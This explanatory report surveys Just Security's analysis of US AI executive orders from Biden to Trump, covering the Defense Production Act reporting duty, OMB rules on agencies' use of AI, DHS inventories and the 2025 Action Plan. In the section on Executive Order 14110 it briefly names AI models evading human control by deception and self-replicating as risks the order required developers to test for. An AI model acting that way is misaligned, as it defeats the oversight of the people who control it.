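# Just Security's coverage of US executive orders on AI, from Biden to Trump

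## What is Just Security, and what did Biden's 2023 order require of AI developers?

Just Security is an online forum for analysis of national security, foreign policy and rights. It belongs to the Reiss Center on Law and Security at New York University School of Law, though the center's *Just Security* page describes it as editorially independent. According to *Broadening the Conversation*, Orey's profile of the site for the law school, it began publishing in September 2013, when American drone strikes were in the headlines, and its founders wanted a wider range of people in the debate. Its contributors include former government officials, academics, lawyers at advocacy groups and people directly affected by American policy. Each article represents its author's view, not the publication's.

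Just Security says it began covering AI in 2020, and its *AI & Emerging Technology* page listed 206 articles by early March 2026. In January 2025, its two editors-in-chief launched a dedicated AI program with the article *Announcing Just Security's Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies Initiative* (Bridgeman and Goodman, 2025). Brianna Rosen, a senior fellow who had worked on national security in the Obama White House, became the program's director.

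Much of this coverage concerns executive orders, which are written instructions from the president to federal agencies. The president can use one to set deadlines, demand reports and tell agencies how to use powers they already have. Binding private companies is harder. *The AI Executive Order*, a November 2023 client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that an order has the force of law only where the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president that power. A later president can revoke an order.

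President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. Most of the order directed agencies, but Section 4.2 applied to the companies building the largest models, and most of the legal argument was about that section.

### The reporting duty

Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from AI developers and from anyone with a very large computing cluster. It covered developers that were building, or showing an intent to build, a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and can be used in many contexts. It must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The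 order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control by deception. A model still met the definition if its developer had added safeguards against those uses.

Developers had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from intruders. They had to disclose who owned and held the model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy, and how those weights were secured. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail or cause harm, and explain what they had done about the problems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, the order itself listed the subjects: biological weapons,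 software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Cluster owners had to report only each cluster's existence, location and computing power.

Section 4.2 did not let the government block a model, and a company could file its report and release the model the same day. Before NIST issued its guidance, a company had to report the results of any tests it had chosen to run, but it did not have to run any. The wording for the period after the guidance is less clear, and some lawyers read it as requiring companies to run the tests.

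### Where the lines fell

Commerce was to decide which models and clusters were large enough to be covered, and the order set default thresholds to apply until then. A general model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 basic arithmetic operations. For a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousandth of that. A cluster was covered if its machines were in one data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

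A common rule of thumb shows what the general threshold meant in practice. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text, the estimate is

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (17 × 10^12) = 1.02 × 10^26,

which is just over the line. With 16 trillion tokens the total falls to 9.6 × 10^25, and the developer would have had nothing to report. Morrison Foerster expected some companies to build just below the threshold for exactly this reason, as the chipmaker Nvidia had done when it designed chips to fit under American export limits.

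In 2023, the threshold was well above the computation used to train most existing systems. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, took 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train, about 1/318 of the threshold. A biological model trained with the same number of operations would have used about three times the separate threshold for such models. According to an account of the White House briefing cited by Morrison Foerster, an official said the threshold was meant to miss current models and catch the next generation.

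The cluster threshold fits the model threshold fairly well, since the duty covered roughly the facilities in which a company could train a reportable model in about a month. A cluster with a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or under twelve days. Real training runs get perhaps a third to a half of that speed, so three to five weeks is more realistic.

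### The fight over the Defense Production Act

Biden needed a statute to make companies report, and the order cited the Defense Production Act. Congress passed that law in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could get what it needed from industry. Its best-known powers let the president require suppliers to fill defense orders first and pay companies to expand production. Presidents Trump and Biden both used it for medical supplies and vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. Using it to collect safety test results from AI developers was new. Even Raul and Mushka (2024), in *The U.S. Plans to 'Lead the Way' on Global AI Policy*, a broadly favorable article on the legal site Lawfare, called the obligations unprecedented.

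Section 4.2 cites the Act as a whole and mentions national defense and critical infrastructure. Commerce gave the detailed legal argument almost a year later, when it proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It relied on a clause that lets the president demand whatever reports are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act, expressly including studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

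Commerce then had to connect chatbots to defense. It argued that makers of aircraft, missiles, satellites and security software already use AI and will need the most capable models to stay competitive. In its view, the government should know how many companies are building such models, in case it has to encourage more of them. Commerce said the government also needs test results, because an unreliable model could cause deadly accidents in military equipment, and information about how models are protected, because an enemy could disable or manipulate a poorly secured one. Finally, the government needs warning of dangerous capabilities, because foreign adversaries or terrorists might use the same models against the United States.

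Opponents had attacked the legal basis well before Commerce published this reasoning. At a House subcommittee hearing on 21 March 2024, transcribed in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), the Republican chair, Nancy Mace, called this use of the Act illegal. She cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general, who argued that the Act allows the government to promote and prioritize production, not to regulate an emerging technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, likewise complained that a law for encouraging production was being used to restrain it.

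Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, made the most careful version of this argument at the hearing. Chilson said the Act deals with threats to industry's ability to supply what defense needs, and there was no such threat because the United States led the world in AI. Even if there were, Chilson argued, collecting reports would not produce more AI, and the Act could not replace legislation while Congress was considering 28 AI bills. Chilson also saw no limit to this reading of the Act, since a president could use it to demand plans and data from companies in any new field.

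Some other testimony overstated the order's burden. Mace spoke of companies handing over their secrets daily, but the order's wording was "on an ongoing basis". Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that developers would have to submit to government-run red-teaming. Section 4.2 required developers to report red-teaming results but gave the government no role in running the tests.

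Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, challenges the use of the information clause while conceding that its language is broad. The reports must serve "the enforcement or administration" of the Act, and Mehra reads the Act's text and history as concerning tangible shortages and emergencies involving minerals, pipelines, ventilators, and vaccines, whereas AI was not in short supply. Mehra adds that a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find sweeping economic or political powers in vague statutes. The Supreme Court used it against the Environmental Protection Agency in 2022.

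Mehra's claim that the reporting duty rested on vague worries about bias, fraud, labeling and lost jobs is weaker than it looks, because the quotations supporting it come from the order's opening statements of purpose. Section 4.2 states its own purpose, which is defense and critical infrastructure, and the tests it lists concern bioweapons and hacking more than bias. Mehra also accepts that courts would probably defer to a president who made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, which is fairly close to what section 4.2 did. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how closely an order has to tie each question to a specific defense need.

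Defenders of the order at the hearing mostly pointed to Congress's failure to act. Gerry Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, argued that when one branch of government fails to act, the others almost have to. None of the 28 bills had become law, and Connolly expected none to. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution said the president had turned to the Defense Production Act because Congress had passed nothing. This may be a good political reason for an executive order, but it doesn't answer Chilson, because inaction by Congress could not authorize the reports if the Act did not.

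Raul and Mushka's defense relied more on law. They argued that courts give presidents considerable deference on national security and that Congress had broadened the Act before. Since 1988, for example, the Act has been the basis for government review of foreign investments. That example only partly supports their defense, though, because Congress amended the Act to add that power.

The government's legal position seems reasonable for some of the order's reporting requirements and weaker for the rest. Counting the companies and computing clusters that could supply advanced AI is close to an ordinary industry study, and Commerce already ran similar surveys covering research, supply chains and finances. A standing duty to report a commercial model's safety tests is further from anything the Defense Production Act had been used for before. No court ruled on whether the Act authorized these requirements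 while the order was in force.

### From survey to proposed rule

The Commerce Department applied the reporting requirement at least once before the argument ended. On 26 January 2024, just within the 90-day deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The White House soon announced that developers of the most powerful systems already had to report vital information, including safety test results.

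Under the proposed rule of 11 September 2024, a company planning a training run or cluster above the thresholds in the next six months would have to notify the bureau each quarter. It would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. For seven quarters after its last reportable activity, it would have to confirm that it had nothing new to report. Commerce estimated that companies would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year complying, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

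The bureau kept the 10^26 threshold for general models and planned a separate survey for biological ones. It changed the cluster test more. The required network speed rose from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, and the machines no longer had to be in one data center. The 10^20 threshold now excluded "sparsity", a shortcut in which chips skip some of the arithmetic. Nvidia's advertised speed for its H100 chip includes this shortcut, which doubles the number. Excluding it raised the number of H100s a cluster needed to reach the threshold from about 50,000 to about 100,000.

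At the hearing, Mace had warned that a government collection of AI companies' secrets would attract foreign spies. Commerce agreed that the information was "extremely sensitive", asked for advice on how to store it, and promised the confidentiality that the Defense Production Act gives to business data. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, wanted the duty to go further. Its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024) asked for fuller reports on red-teaming, a confidential channel for company employees, and a registry of chips.

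No final rule appears to have followed. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the proposal as neither enacted nor finalized, although its copy of the text dates from November 2024. A 2026 bill to overhaul the underlying statute, the Defense Production Act, has provisions on both the definition of national defense and the collection of information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

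### How Just Security's contributors saw the order

Just Security published very little of this legal argument. No title in its AI archive up to early November 2026 mentions the Defense Production Act, and its contributors barely discussed the question in their main articles on the order. They wrote about who would carry out the order, which dangers it prioritized and how long it would last.

On 1 November 2023, Just Security published *Biden's Executive Order on AI Gives Sweeping Mandate to DHS* by Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press. Hendrix argued that one could read the document primarily as a national security order, even though it gave instructions to agencies from Agriculture to Veterans Affairs. The Department of Homeland Security had perhaps the longest list of tasks. It was to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, set up an AI safety and security board,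 report on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, test how well companies that make synthetic DNA screen their orders, and work on visas for AI experts.

Hendrix doubted that the department had earned the role. A Brennan Center for Justice report had found too little transparency in the department's automated immigration systems, and a facial recognition app it used had reportedly failed for Black users. Hendrix suggested that the department should perhaps improve its own record before leading others. This criticism doesn't apply to section 4.2, because the reporting duty went to Commerce. But if Hendrix was right about the order's character, that helps the government's legal case, which depended on the reports being a defense measure.

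Paul Barrett, of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, wrote in Just Security's *Experts React* (2023), a collection of short responses, that the order tried to cover nearly every imaginable risk and so failed to set priorities. He wanted immediate action on deepfakes, political misinformation and fraud ahead of speculative threats to humanity's future. His criticism is debatable as applied to the whole order, which had a good deal on discrimination, consumer protection and privacy, but it is a fair criticism of section 4.2. The administration had chosen a threshold that current models would not meet, and it asked about tests for bioweapons, hacking and self-replication. Deception of the public was covered at most under influence over "real or virtual events".

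In the same collection, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center objected to the order's exemption for national security systems. Bishop Garrison, of the National Security Institute at George Mason University's law school, worried that new AI offices in each agency would add bureaucracy and start turf wars.

Just Security's contributors came closest to discussing the Defense Production Act in their coverage of the House hearing. In *House Meeting on White House AI Overreach Highlights Congressional Inaction* (April 2024), Melanie Geller and Julian Melendi called Biden's use of the Act controversial but did not elaborate. They focused on members of Congress complaining about presidential action on a subject on which Congress had passed no law. They wrote that states were filling the gap, which made people's protection depend on where they lived and gave companies conflicting rules.

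At the hearing, Mace, the Republican chair, presented the lack of AI legislation as a deliberate choice to move cautiously and "first do no harm", arguing that existing laws already covered many uses of AI. Geller and Melendi, who saw the lack of legislation as a failure, reported in Just Security that everyone at the hearing agreed with that view, but the transcript doesn't fully support their account.

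They were more convincing about what the gap meant for the order, a point Barrett and Garrison had made within weeks of its signing. Barrett warned that a successor could reverse the president's instructions, and that they lacked the reach and penalties of a good statute. Garrison welcomed the order as the first overarching American framework for AI, but thought its biggest weakness was that it was an executive order. Both wanted Congress to legislate. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 20 January 2025, when Trump revoked the order, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. If Commerce had put the reporting duty into a final rule, that rule would have needed its own repeal, but Commerce apparently never did.

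## What limits did the two administrations set on the government's own use of AI?

Executive Order 14110 mostly asked AI companies for information. It could go further with federal agencies, because a president can tell an agency to stop using a tool. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets policy for how agencies work, wrote the detailed rules. On 28 March 2024, OMB director Shalanda Young issued memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which gave agencies until 1 December to bring their riskiest uses of AI up to a minimum standard or end them.

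These rules had a firmer legal basis than the reporting duty. When a commenter doubted that OMB could make agencies stop using AI, OMB cited two acts of Congress, from 2020 and 2022, in its published reply, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). M-24-10 therefore stayed in force when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but only until April.

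### How M-24-10 worked

Each agency had 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer. Every agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies also had to publish an inventory of its AI uses at least once a year. From 2024, the inventory had to show which uses were rights-impacting or safety-impacting.

M-24-10 classified AI as rights-impacting if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision that concerned a particular person or organization and significantly affected civil rights, privacy, equal opportunity or access to essential services. Safety-impacting AI could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. OMB also listed purposes, from controlling dams to predicting crime, that it presumed would qualify if AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome.

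OMB's list of rights-impacting uses included using biometrics to determine a person's access to the border. An airport camera that helped border officers match arriving travelers' faces with stored photographs would therefore be rights-impacting by default. A scan at a domestic security checkpoint that only compares a traveler with the photo on their own ID is harder to classify, because the list's entry for public places covered only "one-to-many" searches, which look for one face among many. The agency would have had to ask whether the scan met the general definition of rights-impacting AI or counted as biometric identification in law enforcement.

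Before using the border camera, the agency had to write an impact assessment covering the expected benefit (such as shorter queues), the source and quality of the photographs, and what could go wrong and for whom. It then had to test the camera in conditions close to those of a real arrivals hall. Officials who had not helped develop the system had to review the results, although they could work for the same agency.

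Because the camera was rights-impacting, the agency also had to consult affected communities and check whether the software made more errors for some demographic groups than others. If the agency couldn't adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the camera to make decisions.

Once the camera was running, the agency had to monitor it, review and retest it at least once a year, and train officers to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. It had to tell travelers about the camera and let them choose a human check instead. It also had to notify anyone who suffered an adverse decision because of the camera and let them appeal to a person. Some of these duties applied only "where practicable", and an agency could delay notice during an active investigation.

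The chief AI officer could exempt the camera from all the minimum practices by finding, after a documented risk assessment, that it did not meet the definition of rights-impacting AI. The officer could also waive particular practices if following them would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency had to report either decision to OMB within 30 days, certify each year that it was still valid, and publish a summary where the law allowed. OMB added the yearly certification and public summaries in response to commenters who wanted time limits on waivers, or no waivers at all. OMB could also give an agency up to one extra year to comply.

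### The national security exemption

M-24-10 did not cover AI used as part of a national security system, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons. OMB also exempted the intelligence agencies from the minimum practices. The Defense Department did not have to list its AI uses individually, but it had to follow the minimum practices for systems outside the national security category.

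This exemption drew most of the criticism from Just Security's contributors, starting with the draft memo of November 2023. In *Experts React*, Faiza Patel called the safeguards fairly robust but the exemptions "huge loopholes". Patel accepted that national security might require different procedures, but argued that the order could at least have applied its principles to those agencies. Patel also found the exemption's reach unclear. A White House official had pointed to the statutory definition of a national security system, but other laws and orders can protect further systems in the same way. Bishop Garrison wanted the government to publish its rules for national security agencies alongside the civilian ones, or even earlier, and to black out only the most sensitive parts.

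Patel and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union developed the argument in December 2023 in Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*. They objected to a "two-tiered approach" that, in their view, essentially exempted significant parts of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Their examples included the FBI's use of facial recognition and DHS's Automated Targeting System, which uses secret algorithms to flag travelers for extra scrutiny. They knew of no test of whether DHS's systems entrenched bias, and they cited a 2017 inspector general's report that faulted five DHS social media monitoring pilots for not measuring whether they worked. They wanted one baseline for the whole government, with narrow, public exceptions for specific security needs.

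Several of Patel and Toomey's examples fell under OMB's rules, at least on paper. The final list of presumed rights-impacting uses included facial recognition by law enforcement, social media monitoring and risk assessments of travelers. DHS's 2024 public inventory also listed a passenger-vetting tool that feeds the Automated Targeting System. Patel and Toomey had a stronger case about DHS's domestic intelligence office, which searches Americans' social media posts. That office belongs to the intelligence community, so its uses of AI did not have to appear in the inventory.

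OMB replied that it had no choice about the exemption, because Executive Order 14110 said that the guidance "shall not apply" to national security systems. This is a good answer to anyone who wanted OMB to remove the exemption, but it does not fully answer Patel, who had blamed the order as well as the memo. OMB added that federal law limits which systems agencies can classify as national security systems, and that agencies should not use the classification lightly. It also described commenters' worries about systems that serve both security and ordinary purposes, but gave no specific rule for such systems.

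Biden was supposed to fill the gap with a National Security Memorandum, which he signed on 24 October 2024. Its accompanying framework banned some uses of AI in national security and required safeguards for other high-risk ones. Just Security published expert reactions the next day. The exempted agencies now had their own rules, seven months after the civilian agencies got theirs. But Rachel Levinson-Waldman and Spencer Reynolds, who examined DHS's AI uses in Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* in January 2025, noted that the framework did not require public disclosure. The public had little way of checking whether DHS's intelligence office followed it.

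### Who would enforce the rules

Patel and Toomey had suggested that Congress create a body like the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs. In April 2024 they published two more articles on the subject in Just Security, *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence* and *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, the second of which used the board as its model. The board's independence proved fragile in January 2025, when Trump removed its Democratic members and left it without a quorum.

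In May 2024, Amos Toh and Ivey Dyson examined enforcement in *The Nuts and Bolts of Enforcing AI Guardrails*. M-24-10 left much of this work to the agencies. Each agency's chief AI officer had to both promote AI and police it, and also decide on waivers. Some commenters had asked OMB to make agencies' budgets depend on compliance, but OMB declined to commit to that. The memo also created no rights for the public, so a traveler whom an airport camera misidentified would have had to sue under another law.

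Garrison had worried about the opposite problem, turf wars among too many overseers. OMB let agencies give the job to an existing official, and at DHS Eric Hysen was both chief information officer and chief AI officer. Hysen's work is some evidence that internal review can help. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a "Hurricane Score" to predict which people in its non-detained caseload will abscond. According to Levinson-Waldman and Reynolds, Hysen's team found that ICE was not testing the score enough for bias, ran more tests, found no demographic bias and got ICE to agree to keep testing. Levinson-Waldman and Reynolds objected that this did not address the score's other risks, such as unrepresentative training data.

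### What the 2025 memos kept and dropped

Acting on an order from Trump, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 in April 2025. The new memo has much the same structure, but weaker requirements on discrimination and on individuals' rights to notice and choice.

| Provision | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers | Required | Kept |
| Public inventory | At least once a year | Kept |
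| Risk categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | Merged into "high-impact AI" |
| Definition | Output is "a principal basis" for a significant decision | Kept |
| Presumed uses | Separate lists for rights and safety | One list, including law enforcement and biometrics |
| Impact assessment, testing, monitoring, human oversight | Required | Kept |
| Differences in performance between demographic groups | Agency must test for them | No explicit requirement |
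| Appeal to a person | Required where practicable | Kept |
| Notice of an adverse decision; choice of a human alternative | Required, with exceptions | Dropped |
| Deadline for minimum practices | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

Immigration Impact, a site on immigration policy, reported that some lawyers found the "rights-impacting" standards missing from the new guidance. The label and several duties attached to it are gone, but high-impact AI still includes systems that significantly affect people's rights. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) notes that impact assessments must still cover data about legally protected groups and plans to address negative effects. The airport camera would probably still need an assessment, testing and monitoring, but OMB would no longer explicitly require the agency to compare error rates across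 groups or offer travelers a human check.

The companion memo, M-25-22, covers buying AI and replaced a separate Biden memo from October 2024. M-25-22 requires new contracts to bar vendors from training commercial products on government data without permission, a step M-24-10 had only encouraged. The new memo also favors American-made AI.

M-24-10's minimum practices had been binding for about four months when OMB replaced them with those in M-25-21, which set a deadline sixteen months after the old one. M-25-21 was still the main government-wide standard for agencies' use of AI in October 2026.

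### The rules in practice at Homeland Security

DHS is a useful test case because it uses AI on travelers and immigrants, and two pairs of Just Security authors have studied its AI inventories. When DHS (2024) published its December 2024 inventory, it said it was exceeding government-wide transparency standards. Levinson-Waldman and Reynolds gave it some credit. The inventory covered 158 active uses, up from 67 the year before, and the department had asked for only five extensions.

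They were more critical of how DHS sorted those uses. DHS first presumed that every immigration-related use was rights-impacting, then reversed that for many of them and ended with a total of 39 rights- or safety-impacting uses. In many cases it seems to have reasoned that a tool did not affect rights if a person reviewed its output. For example, Customs and Border Protection has a system that detects people crossing the border. DHS classified it as not rights-impacting because an agent looks at the result before acting, even though the system exists to start the process of finding and detaining people.

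The wording of M-24-10 made this possible. OMB presumed that a use was rights-impacting if AI would "significantly influence" the outcome, but an agency could overturn the presumption if it found that the output was not "a principal basis" for the decision. If the agency reads that phrase narrowly, a tool can heavily influence an officer without being a principal basis for the decision. Levinson-Waldman and Reynolds argue that the phrase should cover any important factor, and that people's tendency to defer to machines weakens human review as a safeguard. Emily Froude of the legal group Democracy Forward made a similar criticism under the 2025 rules in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026), which calls the department's reliance on human review a fallacy.

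Levinson-Waldman and Reynolds would go further and treat every AI use in immigration as rights-impacting. That seems too broad. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* mentions a tool that checks whether an uploaded photo is suitable for a work permit card, which doesn't seem to need the same safeguards as a system for finding people to detain.

Even where DHS accepted that a use was rights-impacting, it often disclosed little. For every such CBP use without an extension, the inventory repeated the same statement that the agency had identified and mitigated the risks, and that the details might be sensitive. This included CBP One, an app for asylum seekers, even though DHS had already published extensive details about the app's AI in a privacy assessment. The inventory omitted other uses. Government records described in Lawfare show that ICE had about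 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23.

DHS's first inventory under Trump's rules came out in January 2026. Tech Policy Press counted 238 uses, including at least 23 that involved facial recognition or related biometrics. DHS classified 55 of the 238 as high-impact. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, found that DHS had often used its power to declare a presumed high-impact use "not high-impact". It did so for ELITE, a tool that extracts addresses from records to produce leads for immigration officers, again reasoning that officers check the leads before acting.

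DHS did classify Mobile Fortify as high-impact. ICE began using this app in May 2025 to send photographs of faces, fingerprints and identity documents to CBP's matching systems. According to EconoTimes, ICE states in its entry that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models. ICE also says there that "sufficient monitoring protocols" exist for harm to civil rights, but gives no results. DHS had until 3 April 2026 to put the required safeguards in place, and FedScoop (2026) reported that the department published its update on them months late.

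Writing in Just Security in October 2026, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford concluded in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. They argue that the inventory discloses too little for the public to assess the risks of particular systems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had found in February that the January inventory contained the required information. The two findings are partly compatible, because the auditors checked whether the information was there, not how well the systems worked. An entry like the one for Mobile Fortify can therefore satisfy the auditors while giving the public almost no information.

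The problem extends beyond DHS. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* found that descriptions in the 2025 federal inventories were typically one sentence long. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reported that some Justice Department agencies had not finished their required assessments.

DHS also has its own AI directive, and a new version took effect in September 2026. It still bans improper large-scale monitoring or tracking of individuals, but Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that the chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in it, including the bans. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that these waivers need no independent review or public notice and never expire. The directive says waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so an officer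 should not be able to use one to escape M-25-21. That condition gives less protection to the department's own bans, because they can go beyond what OMB requires. Levinson-Waldman doubted that the condition would restrain officers much, since a capable one could always assemble a justification. Also in September 2026, ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people.

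## What did Trump's revocation and the 2025 Action Plan change?

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The revocation was one entry in Executive Order 14148, which canceled dozens of Biden's actions without a reason specific to AI. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which dealt with the work agencies had done under Biden's order. A White House summary reproduced in CAIDP's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* distinguishes the revocation from this later order.

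Executive Order 14179 gave the reasons for the revocation. It set a federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as quoted by the law firm Mintz (2025), to promote prosperity, security and "human flourishing". It described some existing policies as barriers to innovation and called for AI free of ideological bias. The order directed Trump's advisers to review all actions taken under Biden's order, have agencies suspend or revise any that conflicted with the new policy, and produce an action plan within 180 days.

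The revocation ended the reporting duty immediately because Commerce had not issued a final rule that would have kept it in force. Most finished work remained in place. NIST's published guidance stayed available, and OMB's memo on agencies' own use of AI remained in effect until April 2025. The revocation did not cancel Biden's National Security Memorandum, which was a separate document. The AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had set up inside NIST, also remained, and Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June.

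Biden had signed another order on 14 January 2025, which opened federal land to AI data centers. Trump initially left it in place. In mid-July Joshua Geltzer, a lawyer at WilmerHale, noted in Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan Is Coming* that the administration was still carrying out the initiative. On 23 July Trump revoked the order and replaced it with his own, which kept the offer of federal land but dropped Biden's clean-energy conditions.

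### What Just Security's contributors expected

Brianna Rosen predicted much of this in *The AI Presidency*, published by Just Security in December 2024, writing that change might be "more evolutionary than revolutionary". Biden's rules were spread across many agencies, and several built on orders Trump had signed in 2019 and 2020. Rosen expected Trump to cut reporting requirements and rely more on existing law, and both forecasts held up. OMB's 2025 memos also fit the broader prediction, since they kept most of the structure of Biden's.

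Rosen's forecast on China was less accurate. Rosen expected Trump to expand Biden's export controls on AI technology and close their gaps. Instead, as Geltzer recounted, the administration revoked Biden's "AI Diffusion Rule", which would have limited chip exports worldwide, and decided to allow sales of certain high-end chips to Chinese buyers.

Other contributors tried to influence the coming plan. In March 2025 Just Security published *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, by Janet Egan, of the Center for a New American Security think tank, and Cole Salvador. They argued that safety work protects innovation, because one disaster can turn the public against a technology. They cited a statistical analysis that associated the 1979 Three Mile Island accident with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide. The government was reportedly planning to fire 500 people at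 NIST. Egan and Salvador wanted it to keep NIST's AI Safety Institute and create a central system for reporting AI incidents.

The nuclear comparison probably overstates what a single accident can do. American utilities had been canceling reactors for several years before 1979, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. But the advice doesn't depend on the size of the effect, and it suited an administration that cared more about American leadership than about safety for its own sake.

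The White House had asked the public for ideas and received more than 10,000 comments. Three days after the deadline, Clara Apt and Rosen published *Shaping the AI Action Plan*, which Just Security's *Tech Policy under Trump 2.0 Series* describes as a thematic roundup of the proposals. One request that would matter later came from OpenAI, which, according to Fortune (2025), asked the administration to protect it and its competitors from the many AI laws that states were expected to pass.

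Geltzer's July preview listed six things to look for in the plan: its scope, and its positions on infrastructure, workers, export controls, America's place in the world and contested legal questions. The legal questions included whether the federal government should block state AI laws and whether companies may train models on copyrighted work. The plan took a position on state laws but did not address copyright.

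### The Action Plan and the orders signed with it

The White House released the 28-page AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan, excerpted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), starts from the claim that the United States is in a race, and that the country with the biggest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the plan is not formally binding. It recommends more than 90 actions, most of which required further steps by an agency or Congress.

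The plan has three pillars. The first, on innovation, covers deregulation, open models, government adoption and research. The second, on infrastructure, covers data centers, electricity, chip factories and cybersecurity. The third covers exports to allies, controls on exports to rivals, and testing models for national security risks.

Trump signed three orders the same day, and these did bind agencies:

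- The order on data center permits told agencies to speed up environmental reviews and make federal land available. It covered projects such as data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand.
- The export order gave Commerce 90 days to set up a program for selling complete packages of American AI abroad. Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* explains that the government would give selected industry proposals priority and access to loans, loan guarantees and risk insurance.
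- The order on "woke AI" limited federal purchases to language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma it meant to exclude.

The woke AI order is less demanding than its title suggests. It applies only to AI the government buys, and it directed OMB to let vendors meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it runs under.

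### How Winter-Levy and others judged the plan

Two days later, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Assessing the Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan* in Just Security. Winter-Levy saw much continuity between the two administrations despite the rhetoric. Both wanted to help American AI companies grow, get agencies to use AI, and reform permitting so that companies could build data centers and power plants. The plan differed in its optimistic tone, its concern with ideological bias, and its proposal to withhold federal money from states with "burdensome" AI laws.

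Winter-Levy criticized the plan most sharply on China. The plan called denying adversaries advanced computing power a matter of national security, but a week earlier the administration had approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a powerful chip for running AI models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the sale as a way to keep rivals "addicted" to American technology. Winter-Levy accepted that the trade-off between these aims was difficult, but found almost no guidance in the plan on how to make it. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, which supports the criticism.

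The plan also left out immigration, though around half of PhD-level AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. Winter-Levy thought the omission made political sense, since skilled immigration divides Trump's technology backers from his populist base, but called it a serious gap in a strategy for beating China. He also found the export program hard to reconcile with tariffs on the allies it was meant to win as customers. Rosen had similarly warned that "America First" could become "America Alone".

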